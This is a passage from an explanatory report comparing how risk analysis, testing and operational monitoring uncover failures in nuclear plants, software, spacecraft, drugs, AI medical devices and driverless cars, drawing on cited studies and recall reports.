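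This argument works well for a regulator deciding about a particular plant today. It is less helpful in judging whether the 1975 prediction was right, because the plants of the 1970s did not yet have those improvements. It also makes PRA very hard to refute, because if every plant is unique and every accident leads to changes, no accident record can count against the current estimate. Siu and colleagues do accept that a large discrepancy should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

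Restricting the comparison to the United States removes the most obvious differences between reactors, but it also excludes nearly all the accidents. The US rate of one core melt in about 3,840 reactor-years is five times the 1975 prediction. Yet the prediction is well within the plausible range that Siu and colleagues calculate, from one in 100,000 reactor-years to about one in 1,250.

An earlier defence of the Reactor Safety Study, *WASH-1400* (1981), appeared in the journal *Nuclear Technology* two years after Three Mile Island. A group of outside reviewers, the Lewis Committee, had complained that the study greatly understated its own uncertainty. *WASH-1400* compared the study's prediction with the experience of light-water reactors, the type used in almost all US plants, and in one version added the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the study's central estimate could not be too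 low by more than a factor of four. The worldwide count of three accidents puts the error almost exactly at that limit, although Chernobyl was not a light-water reactor. A factor of four is still a large error, because it would mean the analysis left out three-quarters of the risk.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can identify important risks even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study showed that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than the large break that designers had focused on. It also drew attention to human error and to single causes that disable several backups at once. Regulators could have acted on these findings without accepting the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. In 1979, a small loss of coolant led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

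The strongest evidence in PRA's favour comes from parts of plants, which fail often enough for their failures to be counted. Siu and colleagues report that PRA estimates of the reliability of individual safety systems agreed reasonably well with operating data for four of the five types compared, and the fifth had too little data to judge. In early PRAs, experts also overestimated how often the events that start accidents would occur. If the figures for the parts were accurate or even pessimistic, the total was more likely too low because analysts had left out scenarios and dependencies.

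Siu and colleagues agree that no practical method can guarantee a complete list of scenarios. The uncertainty ranges in full PRAs typically span a factor of ten or more, but they reflect uncertainty about the model's input values and usually leave out errors in the model itself and scenarios that nobody thought of.

### Slower learning in reactors

Rocket engineers have a failure to study every few launches, while the nuclear industry has had about one core melt per decade. Rose and Sweeting therefore included lesser accidents when they looked for signs that the industry had learned from experience. In energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool's list of 99 events, the accident rate fell from about 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to four in 2010. In the *Guardian*'s list of 16 events, they saw no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years.

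Both lists depend on which accidents became public. Sovacool's list has more than three times as many events for the United States as other countries' rates per reactor-year would predict, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or American observers reported more of them. Even on the favourable list, the accident rate fell by only 60 per cent in 47 years, while on Benjamin and colleagues' curve a rocket's failure rate falls by that much in about 50 launches.

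## Software faults found before and after release

Software records offer the best test of the simplest form of the claim, that people find most faults only after release. Software projects log thousands of faults, often noting who found each one and how. Spacecraft and reactors have so few accidents that one more or fewer can change whether a prediction appears correct.

### Counting faults in open-source projects

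For *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026), Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues collected faults from established open-source projects written in C, C++ and Java. They classed 186,392 faults as found before release and 7,128, less than 4 per cent of the total, as found after it.

The projects' records did not show which faults had escaped, so the researchers wrote a program to infer this. The program searched each project's history for changes whose description contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", then looked up the discussion in which someone had reported the problem. It treated headings typical of users' reports, such as "steps to reproduce" and "expected behaviour", as signs that the fault had appeared in use, and mentions of a failed automated test or a development version as signs that it had not. If the text was inconclusive, the program checked who had written the report,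 since outsiders mostly run released versions. It dropped cases in which the signs were missing or contradictory.

The team checked 400 of the program's decisions by hand and found 12 mistakes. This 3 per cent error rate matters because one group is 26 times as large as the other. If 3 per cent of the larger group belonged in the smaller one, the number of escaped faults would rise from 7,128 to about 12,700.

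There are other reasons not to treat the ratio as an estimate for software in general. The program classified only faults reported in writing, so it missed those that programmers fixed as soon as they noticed them and those that users met but never reported. Nobody knows how the dropped cases would have divided between the two groups. Cotroneo and colleagues collected the faults to compare the groups, not to measure their relative size, and used equal numbers from each for most of the analysis.

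Even so, these data contradict the simplest form of the claim, that most faults come to light only after release. For that to be true, nearly half of the 186,392 would have to be in the wrong group. But this is a success for testing more than for analysis on paper. The program looked for traces of tests, and its results don't show how many faults people found by studying a design. Counting faults also ignores how much harm each one does and how often it causes a failure, a rate that varied enormously among the IBM faults Adams studied.

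### Old code and unwritten assumptions

Cotroneo and colleagues compared the escaped faults with an equal number of other faults from the same projects. The two groups differed most clearly in the age of the function, or small unit of code, that contained the fault. When one fault is picked at random from each group, the escaped fault is in the older function about 81 per cent of the time in C and C++ and about 69 per cent in Java.

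In C and C++, escaped faults were also concentrated in code that programmers had changed and repaired often. In Java, the amount of change made little difference. The length and complexity of the code mattered little in any of the three languages.

Cotroneo and colleagues attribute the pattern to assumptions that build up in old code, such as assumptions about the order of events. A programmer can make a change that looks correct and passes every test but violates an unwritten assumption. Shell's belief that its catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene became outdated in a similar way.

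However, the effect of age is partly a matter of definition. Code written last week has usually not reached users, so any fault found in it counts as found before release. The link with frequent changes in C and C++ is therefore better evidence for the explanation than the link with age, although old code has also had more time to accumulate changes.

Escaped faults took longer to resolve than other faults. The median time from report to closure was 25 days in C and C++ projects and 28 days in Java projects, compared with 14 days for other faults in both groups. The number of people involved hardly differed, which suggests that the extra time went into working out what was wrong.

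### Faults that testers could hardly have found

In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) tried to separate faults that reach users because of careless testing from those that no reasonable test would have exposed. They reviewed 567 bug reports on the office suite OpenOffice, the web content-management system Nuxeo and three add-ons for the programming tool Eclipse. After discarding reports that contained only technical crash data, they studied 119 in detail. They attributed 36 of these faults to poor testing and judged the other 83, or 70 per cent, to be extremely hard to find before release.

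They gave four reasons why a fault could be so hard to find:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Testers could not create the conditions | The add-on EclipseLink ignored code that used lambda expressions, a feature of Java 8. Java 8 did not exist when its developers tested the add-on. |
| Nobody knew that the program had a special case | The add-on Subversive failed to retrieve folders whose names ended in a space. The specification did not mention such names. |
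| Nobody knew how the program's surroundings would behave | EclipseLink could fail under heavy load on one company's version of Java, which changed the order of some operations without documenting it. |
| There were too many combinations to test | Subversive could not compare a file with a link to another file that someone had moved. |

The fourth reason was the most common, as the earlier arithmetic about combinations would suggest. One OpenOffice fault made words inside brackets vanish, but only when a user changed text in the Verdana font to bold italics. The first reason was the least common, with two cases, both in Eclipse add-ons.

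The user's environment contributed to 78 per cent of the 83 hard-to-find faults. Files, databases and similar resources were involved in 49 per cent, the operating system in 20 per cent, and networks, drivers and plug-ins together in about 10 per cent. OpenOffice, for example, crashed when a user opened a document of more than 375 pages. Developers have only a small sample of the files and machines that users have.

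The 70 per cent figure depends on the researchers' judgement, and they wanted to make the case for testing software in the field. Two of them classified the reports independently, and the whole team then settled disagreements. This catches individual mistakes, but it does not correct a shared view of what testers can be expected to do. A tester with a list of awkward folder names might have found the Subversive fault in minutes. Gazzola and colleagues, however, think the figure is too low, because some reports lacked the details that would have shown why a fault was hard to find.

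Most of the failures were easy to trigger once someone knew how, so the difficulty was in thinking of the situation to test. The researchers could reconstruct the steps for 70 of the 83, and in 54 of those cases a user needed at most three actions, given the right file or settings.

The faults were not always obvious in use either. In 44 of the 83 cases, the program kept running and showed no sign of failure that a user would recognise without already knowing the correct result. Users may therefore have encountered many such failures without reporting them.

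These were all desktop and web applications. Gazzola and colleagues expect software that controls physical equipment to have more timing failures and more conditions that testers cannot reproduce. Their sample also includes only faults that escaped. If 70 per cent of the escaped faults in the much larger collection from 2026 were equally hard to find, those hard-to-find faults would make up less than 3 per cent of that collection.

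### Serious anomalies on seven spacecraft

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory keeps the anomaly reports that operators file whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, so its records include near misses. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined 189 critical anomalies on seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999, including Galileo, Cassini and Mars Polar Lander. In 44 cases, the remedy involved the onboard software.

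Eleven of the 44 cases led to a new requirement, and none led engineers to correct an existing one. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, a unit and its backup both failed, which overflowed a queue of messages and caused the computer to restart. On another, drifting debris interfered with the spacecraft's ability to work out its position. The other four required the software to compensate for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned.

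In these 11 cases, the developers had specified the right behaviour for the situations they considered, but had left others out. This supports the accident theorists, though only for a minority of the software changes. Another 24 software changes were ordinary corrections to code or design logic. New requirements were the main type of requirements change, but not of software change overall.

Lutz and Mikulski find it hard to see how better work on requirements could have prevented the 11 omissions, because the circumstances were so subtle or rare. They still recommend thorough hazard analysis and contingency planning, and they credit testing with removing many earlier mistakes. In an earlier study of two similar spacecraft, Lutz found that most critical anomalies during testing involved requirements or the interfaces between components.

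*Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, by the same researchers, goes beyond the onboard software and covers 199 anomalies on the same seven spacecraft. The most common remedy, in 61 cases, was a change to documents or procedures. In 41 of these, engineers wrote a new procedure or updated an old one, and in 17 the right procedure existed but nobody had used it. About a third of the 199 anomalies arose during recovery from an earlier fault, during a special procedure such as calibrating an instrument, or from a hardware failure. Only 18 per cent occurred in a critical phase such as launch or landing.

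Engineers keep writing software for later stages of a mission after the spacecraft has launched, and 29 per cent of these anomalies arose in tests of such updates rather than in flight. Launch therefore does not cleanly separate testing from operation, and neither does the release of any product whose developers keep changing it afterwards.

### Catastrophic failures that simple tests could have prevented

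Rare events are not always hard to prepare for. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five programs, including Cassandra and HBase. Many internet services use these programs to store and process data across large clusters of computers. In 48 of the failures, which the researchers call catastrophic, all or most users lost access to the system or their data.

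The developers had designed these systems to survive the loss of a component. In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly detected a minor error, such as a lost connection, but the code meant to handle that error then caused the failure.

| What was wrong in the 48 catastrophic failures | Share |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only recorded it in a log | 25% |
| The code shut down the whole cluster over a minor error | 8% |
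| The code contained an unfinished section marked "TODO" or "FIXME" | 2% |
| The code was so wrong that running it once in a test would have exposed the fault | 23% |
| The code had a more complicated fault | 34% |
| The failure did not result from mishandling an error | 8% |

The first four rows total 58 per cent, the share that Yuan and colleagues say developers could easily have prevented by simple testing of the error-handling code. In one of these cases, a programmer had written a log message and the word "TODO" in place of the response to an error. When a rare restart of another component produced that error, a user had to stop programs by hand on each of 4,000 machines. Basic checks fail elsewhere too, as they did before the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 (discussed later).

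The events that led to these failures were often complicated, so this result may not contradict the finding that 70 per cent of escaped faults were extremely hard to detect. Of all 198 failures, 77 per cent required more than one event, usually in a particular order. A tester who started with possible inputs would have had to search an enormous number of sequences.

Yuan and colleagues recommend working backwards from the error-handling code. A tester can force an error to occur and see whether the code copes, without having to foresee how the error might arise in use. Leveson advises starting from hazards, rather than from the countless chains of events that lead to them, for the same reason. This method would not have worked for many of the faults that Gazzola and colleagues judged hard to find, because the program had no separate code for the unusual case.

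The shortcut is mainly useful against catastrophic failures, because mishandled errors played a part in only 25 per cent of the other 150 failures. Yuan and colleagues also report that a short automated test of part of a program could reproduce 77 per cent of all 198 failures, and that 98 per cent required no more than three computers. These results help engineers diagnose known failures, but discovering an unknown failure is much harder than reproducing a known one.

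Hindsight may also have made the faults look easier to find than they were. To check whether the lessons applied to unnoticed faults, the researchers built three of the patterns into Aspirator, a program that examines code without running it. They estimated that developers would have prevented more than 30 per cent of the catastrophic failures by using it and fixing what it found. They then ran it on nine widely used systems, where it reported 121 new faults and 379 examples of bad practice. Developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these 500 items by publication.

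The nine systems were already in heavy use, and their developers had other automated tools for finding faults. Aspirator's results therefore show that a simple analysis can reveal faults that both testing and operation have missed, but not how many of those faults would ever have caused a serious failure.

### What mathematical proof removes

Formal verification is a much more demanding kind of analysis. Developers write a precise specification and a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems built this way. Each system stores copies of data on several computers and must keep them consistent even when messages are lost. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 faults.

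| Where the fault was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a single read from the network would deliver a whole request, and crashed when only part of one arrived. |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the program that checked the proofs crashed, another tool could report that the proof had succeeded. |
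| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

A protocol is the set of rules by which the computers coordinate. Such protocols are notoriously difficult to implement, yet the researchers found no protocol faults in the verified systems during more than eight months of work that included a deliberate search for them. In four widely used unverified systems, they found reports of 12 protocol faults from a single year.

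Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups' fault totals. The unverified systems had many more features and users, and the researchers counted those systems' faults from existing reports instead of searching for new ones. The absence of protocol faults in the verified systems is still strong evidence that the proofs worked.

The remaining faults were in the assumptions behind the proofs. To demonstrate a gap in one specification, the researchers changed seven lines of a server's code so that it no longer recognised duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. The server's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a fault. Whether they were right depends on what users expect from the server, which cannot be determined by a proof.

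Proof can therefore eliminate faults before release, but only for the code and properties it covers. The 12 protocol faults made up about 2 per cent of the 555 faults that Fonseca and colleagues sampled from the unverified systems. Another 70 per cent were in data storage and management tools. A team that proved only its protocols correct would eliminate some particularly difficult faults but leave nearly all the others for testers and users to find.

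Testing can catch many of the faults that proof misses. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the places where verified and unverified code meet, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 faults. They designed the tests after finding those faults, however, so the tests would probably detect a smaller share of the faults in a new system.

### AI audits of code already in use

By some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released urgent fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one flaw occurred when a request reached its memory limit at a particular moment. PHP could then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid.

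Both flaws were in parts of PHP that almost every request uses, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). A researcher at the security company Calif reported the flaws on August 11, after reviewers began examining PHP with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them in their own audits.

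Extensive ordinary use had not made the danger clear. Website visitors have no reason to exhaust a server's memory at a precise moment, but an attacker might try to do so thousands of times. For security flaws, the number of requests a program has handled is therefore a poor measure of exposure. The effort skilled people have put into breaking it matters more.

Part of the problem was known before AI uncovered it, however. Greig reports that the memory flaw's history goes back to 2024, when PHP underwent its first external security audit in several years. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes how specialists spent two months modelling possible threats, reading code by hand and running tests, within a scope narrowed by a limited budget. The security team knew of no way to use the memory flaw to take over a server, and every possible repair risked breaking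 other software or slowing PHP down. Work on a repair stalled and restarted for months.

The later AI-assisted reports included something new and also showed that the flaw was more serious than had been thought. The security team then made repairing it their top priority. The cancer centre had similarly underestimated "wrong patient treated", which was on its list of hazards but ranked too low.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the repairs were released. That attempt came about two months after the August report, so the known dates support OpenAI's claim. They also show that attackers were trying to exploit the flaws before users could protect themselves.

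People and AI tools found both flaws by examining the code after release. A log that recorded only dates would list them as found after release, so readers could wrongly conclude that operation revealed them. Developers could find some faults earlier by running the same kind of audit before they release a new version, but one striking case is not enough to estimate how many.

Several teams found the same two flaws, but many others could remain, because similar AI models may miss the same flaws. Overlap between hazard lists likewise does not show that few hazards remain.

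## What monitoring after approval finds in medicine and driverless cars

Regulators must approve new drugs and many medical devices before doctors can use them, and California requires permits for driverless taxis. Regulators then record what goes wrong. These records often come with a measure of exposure, such as the number of drugs approved or miles driven, so researchers can calculate failure rates as well as study individual cases. The FDA approves a drug only after trials on people, so a harm that doctors first notice after approval went undetected in testing as well as analysis.

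### Harms too rare for a drug trial

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases. By the 3/*p* rule, where *p* is the risk per patient, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case requires 30,000 people. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A six-month trial of any size will miss a harm that takes a year to develop.

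A small increase in a common illness is even harder to detect. Suppose one patient in 1,000 would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug causes one more in every 10,000. A trial would need about 1.6 million patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference. If a million people took the drug after approval, they would have about 1,100 heart attacks, 100 of them caused by the drug. Doctors could easily miss those extra heart attacks, though they would probably notice 100 cases of an otherwise rare condition.

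### New drugs after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals from the market for safety reasons, boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) added after approval, and FDA safety communications. According to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, 71 of the drugs (32 per cent) had at least one of these events. There were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

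By this count, most new drugs went more than a decade without a serious new safety problem being found. Other studies use narrower or broader definitions. *How safe are new drugs?* counts only withdrawals, in Canada. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* includes every safety-related change to the labels of drugs for rare diseases. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence.

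| Drugs | What counted as an event | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| 222 new drugs, US | Withdrawal | 1% |
| 528 new drugs, Canada | Withdrawal | 4% |
| 214 drugs for rare diseases, US | Boxed warning, suspension or withdrawal | 14% |
| 222 new drugs, US | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32% |
| 52 cancer drugs approved early, US | Any safety action, including an ordinary new warning | 69% |
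| 214 drugs for rare diseases, US | Any safety-related label change | 69% |

The share exceeds half only when ordinary label changes are included, and only for two groups of drugs that companies often have to test on few patients.

Many of the serious events also concerned risks that doctors already knew about. Of the 31 rare-disease drugs with a serious event, only eight received a new boxed warning, while the other 23 had an existing one strengthened. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* likewise reports that 14 of the 19 boxed warnings the FDA added to antibody drugs after approval followed an ordinary warning about the same risk, typically by more than three years. In NASA's terms, these risks were underappreciated rather than unknown. However, some of the earlier warnings may themselves have come from experience after approval.

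The number of safety events recorded after approval depends on the regulator. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compares how regulators in four countries treated the same 185 drugs. At least one regulator issued a warning or withdrawal for 53 of them, but all four did so for only 17. The French regulator acted on 50 drugs and the Spanish one on 21. Downing told Pharmacy Times that the many new risks found after approval showed that the FDA was taking its monitoring duty seriously, but added that many patients took the drugs before the risks became clear.

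More monitoring does not always reveal more problems. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviews 24 studies that Korean rules required after approval. None of the 22 that measured effectiveness had results significantly different from those of the earlier trials. In one study of a drug for inflammation, 3.1 per cent of patients had a reaction that was not on the label, yet the study reported no significant new safety information. But a study of this kind that enrols only a few thousand patients is as unlikely as the original trial to detect a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

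All these figures measure the share of approved drugs that later had a problem, not the share of each drug's harmful effects that trials missed. They also leave out drugs that trials showed were too dangerous to approve. A third of approved drugs can therefore have a serious new problem even if trials catch most dangerous effects.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA clears nearly all medical devices that use AI through 510(k), a route that does not require manufacturers to test a device on people first. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 per cent, had been recalled, some more than once. Of the 182 recalls in total, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

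Of the 182 recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This comparison could exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. But Lee and colleagues also calculated the time to first recall, using a method that allows for the devices' different ages. They found that 3.4 per cent of devices had their first recall in the first year, followed by about 1.6 per cent a year over the next two years and 0.9 per cent a year over the two after that. This fall of nearly three-quarters is consistent with reliability growth, though it could also mean that the weakest devices were recalled first.

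Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients or their past records, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for year of clearance, medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. Testing on patient data would probably have caught some of the faults. But Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, so they would have counted a device as unvalidated if its manufacturer had tested it without reporting the test.

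The association was even stronger for publicly traded manufacturers, which had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Another possible explanation is that these companies' devices are more widely used, which would give each fault more chances to appear. The researchers did not adjust for the number of units in use. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew that the agency could not confirm the study's figures.

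A device that performs worse than its developer reported may never be recalled. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, sells a tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the tool on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the tool would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. At Michigan, it did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays.

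Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. The failure was hard to see from the bedside because every warning tool sometimes misses a patient or raises a false alarm. To find it, the researchers had to compare thousands of alerts with what happened to the patients. Using a tool therefore reveals this kind of failure only if someone collects and analyses the outcomes.

### How many miles are enough?

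Driverless-car developers cannot list every unusual situation that happens on a road. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. A fleet will then meet an unusual situation about every 10,000 miles. Yet after 10 million miles of testing, it will have met only about 950 kinds, and about nine in ten of the unusual situations it meets next will be of a new kind.

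A new situation doesn't necessarily make a driverless car fail. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path will brake for a mattress or an escaped horse, even if its engineers never thought of either. The number of possible situations is a serious problem only where the right response depends on recognising what is happening.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*p* rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety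 through test drives alone.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the distance in that estimate. It drove those miles while running a taxi service, so most of the evidence about its safety came from operation. Evidence about less severe crashes builds up much faster. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 1.6 crashes that inflate an airbag per million miles, so two million miles without such a crash would show that Waymo's rate is lower.

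### Crash rates compared with human drivers

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published an independent comparison titled *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. With 64 crashes, chance alone means the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent.

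Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times as many miles. By June 2026, its cars had been in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, whereas human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent less common. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses public crash reports and publishes its data so that others can check the calculation. Its figures for human drivers exclude freeways, where Waymo now also drives.

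The reduction measured in San Francisco depends heavily on which crashes are counted. IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The figures also cover different periods, so both could be right. IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes across the four cities, so both organisations report large reductions in the crashes that matter most.

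Driverless and human-driven cars also have different kinds of crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared federal reports from all driverless-car companies with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of the driverless total. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, the driverless car ran into the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was hit.

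The recall reports describe what went wrong, so they are better evidence than the crash rate of how much engineers foresaw. The crash rate can be low even if engineers did not foresee most of the remaining failures.

### Waymo cars that passed school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that was waiting correctly as an obstruction and moved it.

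Waymo's engineers had foreseen school buses, since the cars initially slowed or stopped for them, but they had missed the interaction between an old feature and a new one. This resembles Leveson's component-interaction accidents, although no collision resulted.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22, about a week after the company deployed the release widely. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such incidents. NHTSA had learned of the problem from a news report about a bus in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably already happened, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

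Waymo installed a software repair in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, and reported it as a recall in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations. NHTSA noted in an email to Waymo that Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 violations and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school.

Waymo's repair corrected one cause of its cars passing stopped school buses, but a mistaken answer from a person could still produce the same result. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the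 car drove past.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair. The investigation covers 2,895 cars (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The timing alone does not show that the repair failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the repaired cars had been driving for almost a year, so the weekly rate of incidents could have fallen sharply. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is weaker evidence than a count of incidents would be, because a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it.

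### The Cruise pedestrian crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise had designed its cars to move out of traffic after many types of collision, as a safety measure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that in one crash the software mistook the impact for one from the side. According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), an outside engineering review found no hardware or software failure. This is a narrow sense of "failure", since the car plainly did not do what it should have done.

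Koopman reports that staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The chain of events was unusual, but the hazard, a car driving off with someone underneath, is easy to describe without knowing how the person got there. The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before any remote assistant could intervene. The dragging would not have happened under a rule that the car must stay still after a possible collision with a person until someone had checked. Analysts could have written that rule before the cars went into service.

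Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within seconds, and saw and heard enough to know that it had run over a woman. But Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco did not work out until early the next morning that the car had also dragged her, and the company did not volunteer this to regulators.

Cruise stopped all driverless operation on October 26 and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. After three weeks of simulations and searches through past driving data, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/*p* rule, it would take 30 million miles of driving without such a collision to rule out even the highest rate in that range, one every 10 million miles. Simulation could test the situation much faster, but Cruise didn't know to simulate it until after the crash.

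### Construction zones and flooded roads

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, a familiar hazard on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that its software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

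Waymo's safety committee found the problem by reviewing events from the fleet. It restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway trips on June 25. The first set of changes dealt with planned closures in one city but did not prevent a related failure in another. The seven cases on one day also show a risk of shared software. Unlike one human driver's misreading of a row of cones, a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car that meets the same situation.

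Restricting where a car drives can prevent failures before engineers have a fix. In another recall, NHTSA reported that Waymo cars could slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service, which made the cars less likely to encounter standing water but did not correct the fault.

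An analyst could have named the general hazard in each of these cases in advance: a stopped school bus, a person under the car, a construction zone or a flooded road. Operation revealed how the software would mishandle it. Whether the analysis "missed" these failures therefore depends on how closely an entry in it has to match what happened, as it did with the hospital incident reports. These cases were also serious enough to prompt a recall or investigation, so they do not show what share of all Waymo's or Cruise's failures engineers had foreseen.

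### What the records leave out

Federal rules require driverless-car companies to report even fairly minor crashes, while human drivers often report nothing. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. To compare driverless cars with human drivers more fairly, its researchers kept only the driverless crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22 per cent of 736. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates.

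Companies also write their own crash reports. Jang found 512 reports that listed a police agency in a form field, but in at least 46 per cent of them, the written description did not mention the police. Jang also used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other, based on the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage suggested that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang attributes this partly to how companies describe their own crashes.

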